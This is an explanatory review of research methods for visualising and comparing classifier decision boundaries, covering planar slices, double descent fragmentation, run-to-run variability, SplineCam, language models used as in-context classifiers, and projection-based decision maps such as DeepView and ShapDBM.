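Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, drew planes through three CIFAR-10 training images to test whether two training runs produce the same decision regions. They chose these planes because the regions have structure there. Planes through three images of random noise, or through three pixel-shuffled photographs, were almost uniform. A DenseNet assigned all the noise images to "bird", and a vision transformer assigned them to "frog" or "automobile".

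The paper calls this uniformity inevitable and gives a proof. The proof assumes that an output f, between 0 and 1, changes by at most L/√n per unit of distance, where n is the number of pixel values. For an image of random pixels, f then lies within t of its median value with a probability of at least

1 − L·e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

For ordinary networks, the assumption guarantees very little. In the normally trained CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues attacked, changes of length 0.5 or less altered the class of every image. If the top probability starts near 1 and drops to 1/2 or less over that distance, its slope is about 1, which makes L at least √n, or 55. For t = 0.1, the formula then gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The uniform planes observed in these networks are not mathematically necessary.

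To compare two classifiers, Somepalli and colleagues calculate the share of grid points to which both assign the same class. They average this overlap score over 500 sets of three images, with 2,500 grid points per set. The score measures simple agreement, although they call it "intersection over union". If two models agree on 2,000 of 2,500 points, their formula gives 80%, whereas intersection over union would be 2,000 out of 3,000, or 67%.

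The decision regions differed clearly between families of networks. Convolutional networks of several designs produced similar regions, while those of a fully connected network were far more fragmented. In the example plane, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches without convolutions, both had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, made little difference. Among convolutional networks, wider ones produced more repeatable regions.

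The training algorithm mattered too. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam are common algorithms, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can be added to such algorithms to favour weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The table gives the overlap between runs of the same network and, for SGD, the test accuracy.

| Network | Overlap, Adam | Overlap, SGD | Overlap, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
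|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
| VGG-19 | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |
| Vision transformer | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |

Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, yet they disagreed on 16% of the grid points. Much of the disagreement is therefore on blended images, which the networks are never given in use. Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean higher repeatability, since the vision transformer was less accurate than the MLP-Mixer but had higher overlap.

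Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but have very different decision boundaries. The accuracies they report contradict the claim of similar predictions, because networks that score 95.30% and 75.49% must disagree on at least 19.8% of the test images. The boundaries may differ partly because the transformer learned the task less well, so a fair comparison would need networks of equal accuracy.

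They also tested distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a trained "teacher". In almost every pairing, the student's regions overlapped more with the teacher's than did the regions of a normally trained network that started from the same weights. Distillation thus passes on some of the boundary's shape as well as the labels of the training images.

### Fragmentation at the threshold of fitting

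The paper's best-known result concerns network size. Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with different numbers of filters per layer, set by a width k that is 64 in the standard network. They trained each version for 4,000 epochs, once with clean labels and once with 20% of the labels replaced at random. With the partly random labels, test error fell until k = 4, rose to a peak at k = 10 and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is near the smallest size at which a network can fit its training labels.

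At k = 4, the network fitted few of the wrong labels and its regions were smooth. At k = 10, it fitted most of the training data, but the regions broke into many small pieces. By k = 20, most of the pieces had gone. To check that the example pictures were typical, the researchers counted the connected single-colour patches in each slice and averaged the count over 1,000 sets of three images. The average peaked sharply near k = 10. With clean labels, it had a smaller peak near k = 7, although test error showed no double descent. The overlap between runs also dropped near the threshold, so the pieces appeared in different places each time.

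The extra errors have two possible explanations. Each wrongly labelled image might need a bubble of the wrong class around it, and test images might fall into these bubbles. Or the boundary might oscillate in ways that fitting the labels does not require. Somepalli and colleagues favour oscillation for two reasons. First, the widest networks fit almost all the wrong labels with far fewer pieces, so fitting the labels does not require the fragmentation. Second, beyond k = 10 the bubbles grew while test error fell. The researchers measured bubble size by searching for the edge of the region in ten random directions from each of 5,000 images. At k = 10 the wrongly labelled images lay just inside a region of their assigned class, and at k = 64 they lay in the middle of one.

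This is a good argument against bubbles as the main cause. The case for oscillation is less complete, because the researchers counted pieces among blends and measured errors on real images, but didn't show that the misclassified test images lie in the pieces. Some pieces may also be cuts through one connected region, like the arms of the horseshoe. Calling k = 10 the exact fitting threshold is also imprecise, because in the paper's supplement, networks of that width still fail to fit some of the wrong labels.

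### What later work on training runs adds

An overlap score averages over places, so it does not show whether disagreement affects all inputs a little or a few inputs a lot. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that repeated runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet make approximately independent errors, meaning that a run's mistake on one test image barely changes its chances of a mistake on another. Independent errors largely average out, so with 10,000 test images and an error rate of 5%, they would make accuracy vary between runs by a standard deviation of at most 0.22 percentage points. Jordan also found that runs differ very little in accuracy on the wider population of images that the test set is drawn from, so a slightly better test score is mostly due to luck rather than a better boundary.

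The class predicted for a particular input can still depend on the choice of training run. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 classifiers on medical images, 50 for each combination of data set and architecture. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, a statistical test could separate only two of the 1,000 networks from the best one in their group. Yet the share of images to which the 50 networks did not all assign the same class ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

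The 50% figure would tend to rise with more networks, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks classifies it differently from the rest. The statistical test is also weak on small test sets. In one ultrasound group, accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points, yet the test detected no difference in quality. The instability was concentrated in particular images, while others received the same class from all 50 networks. Some of those unanimous classifications were wrong, so agreement between runs is evidence that a boundary is stable but not that it is correct.

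Lockfisch and colleagues also tested whether larger networks agree more, as the wider networks did in the 2022 slices, by comparing two sizes of one architecture, with 5.3 and 19.5 million weights. On retinal scans, the larger size raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images that all networks assigned to the same class rose by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and unanimity by 12.8 points. On the other three data sets, both accuracy and unanimity barely changed. Larger size seems to increase agreement only where it also improves accuracy. The 2022 slices could not show this because the wider networks there were usually more accurate as well.

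The source of randomness has a less consistent effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports that models of similar accuracy made conflicting predictions for up to about half the cases. On some data sets, models that differed only in the order of their training examples or in dropout were more accurate and more consistent than the rest, but this pattern was unclear on one harder data set.

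Two runs can make nearly the same predictions with different confidence. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained a small network 100 times under each of several conditions to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. For every test image they recorded the logit gap, the difference between the two logits, and compared each network's gaps with those of the average of the other 99 networks. They measured variability by the share of test images they had to discard before a statistical test no longer detected a difference between the two sets of gaps.

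They show two networks with similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the average, one of which has many more logit gaps near zero. They suggest that this network may be easier to attack. That does not follow directly, because the logit gap is the score difference F, which must be divided by its slope to estimate distance to the boundary. Differences in the gaps also kept shrinking during training long after test accuracy had settled.

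### Computing the boundary exactly with SplineCam

A grid shows the class only at its points. A 50 by 50 grid on a square of side 4 has a spacing of 0.08, so it can miss an island narrower than that. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by calculating where the boundary crosses the plane.

Their method relies on networks whose units are piecewise linear, such as the ReLU. Each unit has a fold, the set of inputs at which it switches from one linear rule to another. A ReLU folds where the number it receives passes zero. Between folds the network computes a single linear formula plus a constant, and the parts of input space where one such formula holds are its linear regions. SplineCam finds the regions within a chosen polygon on a plane:

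1. The fold of each first-layer unit crosses the plane as a straight line. These lines cut the polygon into smaller polygons.
2. Inside each polygon, the first layer's output is a fixed formula Ax + b. A second-layer unit with weights w and constant c therefore folds where w·(Ax + b) + c = 0, which is again a straight line, though a different one in each polygon. Where this line passes through the polygon, it cuts it further.
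3. The program repeats this for every later layer, updating the formula in each new polygon.
4. In each final polygon, the program sets the network's output to zero, for a classifier with two classes and one output. The solution is a straight piece of the boundary, or nothing.

The network relu(x) + relu(y) − 1, with two inputs and two ReLUs, is small enough to analyze by hand. The ReLUs change slope at x = 0 and y = 0, so the linear regions are the four quadrants.

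| Quadrant | Output | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y > 0 | x + y − 1 | The line x + y = 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| x > 0, y < 0 | x − 1 | The line x = 1, from (1, 0) downwards |
| x < 0, y > 0 | y − 1 | The line y = 1, from (0, 1) to the left |
| x < 0, y < 0 | −1 | None |

The boundary runs from the left along y = 1 to (0, 1), then diagonally to (1, 0), then down along x = 1. It bends only where it crosses a fold. The output is −1 wherever x and y are both negative, so the class never changes there. If the sum fed another ReLU instead of ending the network, the same bent line would be that unit's fold, which is how deeper layers get folds with corners.

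The hard part is keeping track of the regions. After finding where the lines cross, the program treats the crossings as a network of points and edges and searches for the smallest closed loops, each of which encloses one region. Since n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of units.

Humayun and colleagues timed SplineCam on a machine with eight graphics processors. For an untrained network with 8,002 inputs and a single layer of 1,000 units, it took 134 seconds to find 132,569 regions. For a small convolutional network that separates two breeds of cat, it took 5 to 14 minutes per plane to find 60,455 to 119,895 regions. For VGG16, a network with 138 million weights, it took around 7 minutes to find about 1,000 regions. The time also grows roughly in proportion to the area of the slice, so large slices of large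 networks take a long time.

Once the boundary is known exactly, the program can generate any number of inputs on it for people to inspect. Humayun and colleagues did this for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, using a plane that passed near a 3 the network had misclassified as a 2. Some of the images generated on the boundary between the two digits were plainly threes, so the network's region for 2 reaches into images that a person would call 3. By contrast, images on the boundary between "top" and "trouser" in another network, trained on Fashion-MNIST, had features of both garments, as one would hope.

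The example shows the benefit of an exact method, which finds inputs on the boundary rather than merely near it. But it is only modest evidence of a defect. Humayun and colleagues say only that the boundary there could be suboptimal, and they judged a handful of images by eye. The plane already contained a known mistake, and all the generated images are combinations of the three that define the plane.

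On the same MNIST plane, a fully connected network had 318 linear regions, while a convolutional network had 8,814 despite having fewer weights. The higher count does not by itself mean a more complicated decision boundary, because crossing most borders between regions does not change the predicted class. Humayun and colleagues report that planes with more regions also had more strongly curved boundaries, but they base this on the three cat planes.

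With many classes, a picture that shows every place where any two classes have equal probability can make the decision boundary look much denser than it is, because ties below the top score are not part of the boundary. The researchers drew all of these ties for a VGG11 network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, or 19,900 pairs of classes.

SplineCam requires piecewise-linear units, which excludes networks with smooth units and the attention layers of ordinary transformers. The theory covers max-pooling, an operation that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, but for simplicity the researchers replaced it in the VGG networks with averaging and larger steps between filter positions, so those pictures show modified networks. SplineCam removes the error of the grid, but it handles only one plane at a time, so the problem of choosing the plane remains.

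### Language models as classifiers

The grid method also works on classifiers that were not trained for the task. Through in-context learning, a large language model can classify points using examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If each point consists of two numbers, the plane is the whole input space, so the picture omits only what lies between grid points.

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts that listed number pairs, each labelled "Foo" or "Bar", and asked for the label of one more pair. Each picture took 2,500 prompts, one for each point on a 50 by 50 grid. The predicted class was the label with the higher logit for models with public weights, and the label the model wrote for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

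Given 128 examples from two classes that a straight line could separate, all the language models tested, from one with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-4o, produced ragged boundaries with scattered islands. The larger models' boundaries were not visibly smoother. Conventional classifiers, such as a small neural network, produced smooth boundaries from the same kind of data. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 made Meta's Llama-2-7B more accurate, but its regions remained fragmented.

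The boundary also moved with details that should be irrelevant. Shuffling the same 32 examples changed it, and so did renaming the classes. Storing the weights with 4 bits of precision instead of 8 flipped the predicted class where the model gave each label a probability of about 50%. Since Zhao and colleagues ran all the public models at 8 bits, some of the raggedness may come from rounding. For the OpenAI models, isolated specks may be due to chance if the model sampled its answers from its probabilities.

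Further training on the 128 examples did not smooth the boundary, but training on 1,000 artificial classification tasks did, provided that it changed the early or middle layers and not just the output layer. Training on tasks with straight boundaries also helped with curved boundaries and with tasks that had three or four classes. The researchers also smoothed the boundary without changing the weights. They found the grid points about which the model was least certain, labelled them with a reliable conventional classifier and added them to the prompt. This gave smoother boundaries and better accuracy than adding the same number of random points, but it requires a source of correct labels.

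Zhao and colleagues report the same irregularity on six text tasks, including hate speech detection, but this extension to text is weak. They converted each text into a vector, reduced the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a projection method that distorts distances, and gave the language model only the resulting pair of numbers. The plots therefore show how the model classifies t-SNE coordinates, not sentences.

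A newer test found much more orderly boundaries. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, 60 labelled points in each of 20 two-dimensional tasks, from simple clusters to spirals and checkerboards. The model then labelled a 20-by-20 grid of points in batches of 100, without tools. The researchers repeated this ten times in shuffled order and took the majority label for each point.

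They then looked for conventional classifiers that produce the same regions. The best match was a Gaussian process, a method that predicts from nearby examples and weights them by distance. It matched Claude's label on 91.6% of the grid points, while copying the label of the nearest example did so on 91.0%. The remaining differences were mostly near the boundaries. For Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the best matches were also distance-based methods.

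The two studies do not directly show that newer models draw smoother boundaries. The newer study takes the majority of ten answers, which removes isolated specks that a single answer would leave in the picture, and it uses a coarser grid. Copying the nearest example also produces jagged boundaries, with an island around every stray label. Rerunning the 2024 prompts on a current model would settle the question.

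Garnelo and Czarnecki's more important finding is that a map of Claude's decisions on two columns gives a false impression of how it handles wider tables. They spread each of the artificial two-dimensional tasks over up to 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. The points still lay on a plane, and conventional classifiers did as well as before or better, but Claude's accuracy fell rapidly. On most of the real data sets, it scored no better than always guessing the most common class once there were about 16 columns. None of 252 conventional classifiers agreed with more than 64.8% of its predictions there.

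Asking the model for its rule did not help much either. In a separate test on the same 20 tasks, Claude labelled 40 new points and stated a formula for its decision. Both the predictions and the formula fitted the true pattern in 6 tasks. In 4 others, the predictions were mostly right but the formula described a different boundary, and in the remaining 10 neither fitted.

No such grid exists for free text. Liang and colleagues define a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which at least two outputs tie for the highest probability. They add that this boundary is infeasible to compute directly because the vocabulary is large and the model generates text word by word.

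### How many slices a claim needs

The number of slices needed depends on the claim. One slice is enough to prove that something exists. If it contains an input that is clearly a 3 and the classifier labels it 2, the mistake is real no matter how the researcher chose the plane. But one slice cannot show that such mistakes are common, especially if the researcher drew many slices and kept the most striking.

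A claim about what is typical needs a random sample of planes, and the sample size is the number of planes. Neighbouring points on a plane usually have the same class, so the 1.25 million points in the overlap score carry far less information than 1.25 million independent tests. If the score varied between planes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 20 planes would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, too large to distinguish most of the training methods compared above. With 500 planes, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. A claim about an architecture also needs several trained networks of that architecture, because more planes do not make up for too few training runs.

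Humayun and colleagues suggest that a single plane may sometimes be enough, but their test does not justify describing the boundary from one plane. Around each of five TinyImageNet images, they drew 20 small planes in random orientations and measured the areas of the linear regions. The average area varied between planes only 3 to 8% as much as individual areas varied within the most variable plane. However, averages vary less than individual values, and with 1,000 independent regions per plane, chance alone would give about 3%. The test also measured the size of linear regions, which may be similar in every direction even when the boundary is close in one direction and far away in another.

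Researchers can also choose planes that show the worst case. Paiton and colleagues, for example, cut along the directions of the closest adversarial examples. Such a plane shows how close the boundary comes to an input, so it is not representative of the rest of the boundary.

Claims that a defect is absent are the hardest to support. If 300 randomly chosen planes show no defect, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of planes chosen in the same way would show it. This doesn't limit the share of inputs affected, because a defect can occupy a sizeable part of input space while almost every plane misses it. Suppose a ball-shaped region of the wrong class lies near an image and has a radius half as large as the distance from the image to its centre. In n dimensions, a randomly oriented plane through the image hits the region with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁻², which is 1/2 in three dimensions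 and about 1 in 10⁹²⁴ for CIFAR-10.

Planes through real images can miss defects even though they are not randomly oriented. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that responds to a white patch in one corner. If the three images that define a plane are all dark in that corner, every blend of them is dark there too, so no triangle between such images contains the patch.

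## Maps of a whole data set

A slice through three images usually misses all the others in the data set. Researchers draw a decision boundary map to see how a classifier treats thousands of images at once. Each pixel stands for a synthetic input and is coloured by the class the classifier predicts for it. Dots mark the real images.

### How a map is made

Most later work builds on the method of Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*. It has four steps:

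1. A projection gives each image in the data set a position on the page, so that similar images land close together.
2. A program learns an inverse projection from these pairs of images and positions. The inverse projection takes any position on the page and returns a synthetic image.
3. The program applies the inverse projection to every pixel of the map.
4. The classifier labels each synthetic image, and the program colours the pixel by that label.

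In the 2019 version, real images that land on a pixel also help determine its colour, and a pixel is paler if the classifier assigned its inputs to different classes.

The usual projections are t-SNE and UMAP. Both convert the distances between images into similarities that fall quickly with distance, then move the dots around until the similarities on the page match as well as possible. For two dots a distance d apart on the page, UMAP's similarity is 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ), where a and b are settings. With both set to 1, the similarity is 0.5 at a distance of 1, 0.1 at a distance of 3 and about 0.01 at a distance of 10. Dots 10 apart and dots 20 apart both have a similarity near zero, so the match is nearly as good at either distance. The projection therefore preserves close neighbours much better than long distances, and the width of a gap between two clusters is a poor measure of how much their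 images differ.

t-SNE produces positions only for the images it receives and has no formula for the blank areas between them, so the inverse projection has to be learned from examples. The usual choice is NNInv, a neural network that takes the two page coordinates and learns to output the matching image. Other methods take a weighted average, in which nearby dots count for more. If the weights were the similarities above, a pixel at a distance of 1 from one dot and 3 from another would have weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Its synthetic image would be 83% the nearer image and 17% the other.

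### Choosing the projection

Rodrigues and colleagues tested 28 projections with four kinds of classifier. They began with two classes from Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and ankle boots, which a flat boundary can separate. All four classifiers were at least 99.9% accurate on this task, so a good map should show two compact regions with a smooth border. The researchers judged the 112 maps by eye and kept five projections for a harder test with all ten classes. t-SNE and UMAP performed best, and the researchers recommended UMAP because it is faster.

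Some of the rejected projections produced ragged or broken regions for the same easy task and the same accurate classifiers, so a projection alone can make a map look fragmented. In the ten-class test, maps made with one projection looked quite similar for all four classifiers, but changing the projection changed the maps a great deal, which suggests that much of what a reader sees on such a map comes from how the projection lays out the data.

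The selection also favoured projections that produce tidy maps. A projection that draws compact regions for every classifier would have passed the two-class test, and the experiment included no classifier known to have fragmented regions that a good map should show.

### Islands and distances on the page

Maps of harder tasks contain many small islands of one colour inside another. Rodrigues and colleagues give three possible causes. The projection may have placed an image among others it does not resemble. The classifier may have correctly separated similar images that belong to different classes. Or the classifier may have made a mistake. Marking misclassified test images on the map helps to identify mistakes, but an unmarked island could have either of the other causes.

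To reduce the islands caused by bad placement, the researchers score each dot by comparing its nearest neighbours on the page with its nearest neighbours in input space. The score is the number of images that appear on both lists, divided by the number of distinct images across the two lists. If each list has 10 images and 5 are on both, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. The program removes the 15 to 20% of dots with the lowest scores before building the map. This smooths the borders, but unusual images are often hard to place, so the filter may remove some of the images most worth inspecting.

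A pixel's distance from a border on the map is also a poor guide to its distance from the decision boundary in input space. Rodrigues and colleagues estimated the input-space distance for the pixels of several maps and found that it could differ greatly between pixels equally far from a border. One of their methods finds the nearest real image with a different predicted class and locates the change of class on the line between the pixel's input and that image. Another uses adversarial examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarial estimate was tiny for almost every pixel, even deep inside the coloured regions, because very small changes to the input could change the network's prediction.

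The researchers preferred the estimate based on real images, which was faster and gave a more readable picture. This estimate is the wrong choice for judging robustness, because the adversarial search had already found much smaller changes.

### Faster maps and a use in geology

A map of 256 by 256 pixels requires 65,536 synthetic inputs, and doubling its width and height quadruples that number. *Computing Fast and Accurate Decision Boundary Maps* (Grosu, Wang and Telea, 2024) describes a faster method that concentrates on the places where a border may run. The program divides the map into blocks and classifies the input at the centre of each one. If a block has the same class as all its neighbours, the program fills in the whole block with that class. Otherwise it splits the block into four and repeats the process, down to single pixels if necessary. This was more than ten times faster than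 classifying every pixel. On an MNIST map of 256 by 256 pixels, only 8 pixels got the wrong class.

The method assumes that regions are wider than a block. With 32 blocks across a map 2,000 pixels wide, the centres are about 62 pixels apart, so an island 60 pixels wide can lie between them and disappear. The fast version is good for an overview but risky for finding small fragments. Wang, Grosu and Telea later extended the method to maps of continuous quantities, such as boundary distance, in *Computing Fast and Accurate Maps for Explaining Classification Models*. Their version splits a block when the values around it differ by more than a threshold.

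Maps are easier to interpret when the inputs have a few meaningful features. In *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, Wang (2025) mapped a classifier that infers the type of ore deposit from 11 trace elements in the mineral pyrite. The classifier was 91% accurate on test data, and the map scored 88%. Wang then coloured the same map by the amount of each element in the synthetic inputs. Nickel above 1,000 parts per million coincided with the region for magmatic nickel-copper deposits, and lead between 10 and 100 parts per million matched the region for one type of gold deposit. A geologist can compare these ranges with what is known about the deposits, whereas a similar map for one pixel of a photograph would mean little.

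Wang also treats samples near a border on the map as less certain. Distances on the map are unreliable, so this should be checked in the original 11 dimensions.

### DeepView

Ordinary projections compare images by their pixel values, so two photographs can land together because both have a blue background, even if the classifier treats them differently. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, gave UMAP a distance that also depends on the classifier's predictions. Their program moves from image x to image y along a straight line, through equally spaced points p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, and adds up the changes:

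d(x, y) = Σ [(1 − λ) · J(pᵢ₋₁, pᵢ) + λ · ‖pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁‖].

J is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class probabilities at two neighbouring points. It is zero if the probabilities are the same and about 0.83 if the classifier is certain of a different class at each point. The constant λ sets the balance between inputs and predictions, and the researchers used 0.65.

For two images a distance of 1 apart, DeepView's d is 0.65 if the prediction stays the same all along the line between them. One abrupt switch between two certain predictions adds 0.35 × 0.83, or 0.29, for a total of 0.94. If the line leaves the class and comes back, there are two such switches and d is 1.23, even though both images have the same predicted class. DeepView can therefore keep two parts of a class apart on the map when another class lies between them.

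The distance is defined by the shortest path of any shape. Using a straight line as an approximation saves time, but it can make connected parts of a region appear separate, such as the two arms of a horseshoe shape.

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 test images and a network with 91.7% accuracy. To check the projection, they predicted the network's label for each image from its five nearest neighbours on the map. These predictions matched the network's label for 96.3% of the images with DeepView and 18.3% with ordinary UMAP; guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. DeepView's figure is high partly because the method uses the network's predictions to help position the images. The result shows that the layout reflects those predictions, but not that the network separates the classes well in input space.

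Another check of the inverse projection compared the network's label for a real image with its label for the synthetic image at the same position. On CIFAR-10, the labels agreed for 99.5% of the images used to fit the inverse projection, but for only 83.3% of those held out. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%. Most pixels on a map have no real image, so the held-out figures are the better guide to how reliable those pixels are, although the CIFAR-10 figure is based on only about 90 images.

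**Outliers, adversarial examples and poisoned data.** In an artificial two-dimensional data set, DeepView showed a small island around a single point of another class, which the classifier had overfitted. For the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers added an adversarial picture of a ship to the data. On the map it lay in a small "car" area surrounded by "ship". They then generated images at several positions in and around this area. The images all looked like similar ships, but the predicted class changed from ship to car and back.

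These mistakes are real, since the network did classify ship-like inputs as cars, but they may not form a closed pocket in input space. The area may connect to the main "car" region in a direction that the map does not show, as Swaminathan and Akgün's results for other classifiers would suggest.

Schulz and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Fashion-MNIST network, which still classified 90% of clean images correctly. They mapped 600 test images, 20 of which carried the attacker's pattern. On the map, part of the area classified as trousers lay unexpectedly close to the bags. Synthetic images from that part showed bags with a mark in the top right corner, which the network classified as trousers.

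An inspector could have found this backdoor by looking at the map and checking the odd neighbours, but only because the data already contained the 20 marked images. A map made from only clean images would be unlikely to include the mark, just as a slice through three clean images would miss it.

Calculating the distances took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer. The time grows with the square of the number of images because the program compares every pair. Going from 300 images to 60,000 raises the number of pairs from 44,850 to about 1.8 billion. Drawing the whole map takes additional time. Grosu and colleagues report that a DeepView map of 250 by 250 pixels took over two hours, compared with about 10 seconds for other methods.

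DeepView also changes the layout whenever the classifier changes. This makes it hard to compare two classifiers, or checkpoints from one training run, because a dot may have moved for reasons unrelated to its own prediction. A projection based only on the data keeps every dot in place.

### One curved surface through input space

*Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) examines a more basic limitation that all these maps share. An inverse projection turns two map coordinates into an input with perhaps thousands of dimensions. If the mapping is smooth, all the inputs it can produce lie on a two-dimensional surface in input space. The borders on the map are the lines where this surface crosses the true decision boundary. The map therefore shows a curved slice of input space that passes near the data, and a higher resolution only adds more points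 on the same surface.

Wang and Telea first showed which part of the input space a decision map covers. They used three measurements of 100 iris flowers from two species, so the whole input space was three-dimensional and could be drawn. They trained six classifiers and made maps with three methods: DBM, which combines UMAP with NNInv; SDBM, which trains one network to learn the projection and its inverse together; and DeepView. In every case the map covered a surface that cut through the true boundary roughly at right angles. The DBM and SDBM surfaces were smooth and missed many of the data points, while the DeepView surface was rougher and stayed close to them.

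For larger data sets, the number of dimensions the inputs locally fill was estimated by taking each input's 120 nearest neighbours and counting the perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of their variation. The table compares the original data with the same data after projection and inverse projection.

| Data set | Original data | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters, 100 dimensions | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
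| Smartphone motion data, 561 dimensions | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| MNIST, 784 dimensions | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

A map that covers only a surface can still have an estimated dimension above 2, because a strongly bent surface can extend in several directions within one group of neighbours. When the researchers zoomed in on such areas of DeepView's maps, the estimate fell to about 2. The estimates for the original data are rough, and the MNIST figure is well above the 13 to 33 dimensions found in earlier studies, but the gap between the data and the maps is large even with those lower figures.

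Wang and Telea acknowledge the obvious objection that any map drawn on a flat page must produce a surface. But they point out that some curves and surfaces are so crumpled that they fill a higher-dimensional space. Existing inverse projections are far too smooth to do this, so the result is largely what one would expect. It is useful because it shows how little of the input space a full page of colour covers.

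### How the surface creates false fragments

A map can make a classifier's regions look fragmented when they are not. Suppose each input has three coordinates, x, y and z, and the classifier predicts A where z is positive and B elsewhere. The boundary is flat and each region is in one piece. The data set contains many B inputs at z = −1 and two A inputs at z = 1. If a projection keeps x and y but drops z, the two A inputs can appear far apart on the map, each surrounded by B dots.

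The surface must lie near z = −1 around the B dots and rise to z = 1 at each A dot to return the right inputs there. It rises through the boundary around each of the two A dots, so the map shows two islands of A. In input space, however, the straight line between the two A inputs stays at z = 1, inside region A. The islands appear only because the projection dropped the coordinate that the classifier uses.

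With real photographs this can happen across the whole map. Schulz and colleagues measured 18.3% for ordinary UMAP on CIFAR-10, which means that most dots had neighbours of other classes. A surface that passes through such a mixture has to cross the boundary repeatedly.

A map can also fail to show a real split. In the iris experiment, a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, had a region in two pieces. The DBM map showed the split, but the SDBM and DeepView maps did not. A map without splits therefore doesn't prove that every region is in one piece. As on a flat slice, an unbroken patch does show that the inputs in it are connected, if the pixels are fine enough and the inverse projection is continuous.

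One response is to let the user move the surface. In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) train a network to encode, in 16 extra numbers per image, the information that the projection loses. A second network turns these numbers and the image's position on the page back into an image. For a blank position, the program interpolates the extra numbers from those of nearby images. The user can then pull part of the surface towards a chosen real image, with separate controls for the strength of the pull and how far its effect spreads.

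This makes more inputs reachable, but each one is generated from only 18 numbers, two for the position and 16 for the rest, so they cannot fill the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The main demonstration changes the expressions of animal faces, so the method has yet to be tested for finding classifier defects. Graph-based views of predictions don't use synthetic inputs.

### Measuring the quality of a map

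Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, recommend choosing between methods by measured quality as well as by speed and smoothness. Three measures are common:

- Map accuracy is the share of real images that land on a pixel with the right colour, usually the class that the classifier predicts for the image itself.
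- Reconstruction error is the difference between a real image and the synthetic image at its position.
- Map consistency starts from a pixel instead of a real image. The program generates the pixel's synthetic input, projects that input back onto the page, generates another synthetic input there and checks whether the two have the same class.

Map accuracy and reconstruction error test a map only where there are real images. Consistency covers the blank areas, but a consistent map can still leave out most of the input space.

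Published consistency figures need careful reading. In their paper on faster maps, Wang, Grosu and Telea list consistencies for a neural network on MNIST of 0.28 with UMAP and NNInv, and only 0.09 with SDBM. If these are shares of pixels that keep their class, both maps are very unreliable away from the data. But in the same table, the values are highest for decision trees, whose maps are the noisiest, and lower for the smoother SDBM maps, as one would expect if the figures were shares of pixels that change class. The figures support the paper's point that fast and slow maps score alike, but readers would need to rerun the code before using them to judge the maps themselves.

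Another check is to measure the distance from each synthetic input to the nearest real one. Where that distance is large, the colour shows how the classifier handles inputs unlike any in the data set.

### ShapDBM: projecting what the classifier uses

If false fragments come from projecting the wrong features, a projection based on the features that matter for the classifier's predictions might avoid them. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) does this with Shapley values, which measure how much each input feature contributes to a prediction.

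Suppose a classifier gives the class "3" a probability of 0.1 when shown neither of two pixels, 0.5 when shown only the left one, 0.3 when shown only the right one, and 0.9 when shown both. Adding the left pixel raises the probability by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.6 if the right one is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The right pixel's value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.8. Calculating exact values for a whole image would require testing too many combinations of pixels, so the researchers used an approximation designed for neural networks.

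They calculate these values for every pixel of every image and apply t-SNE to the values instead of the images. The classifier still needs images as input, so the inverse projection, NNInv, learns to map the new positions to the original images. The remaining steps are the same as for an ordinary map.

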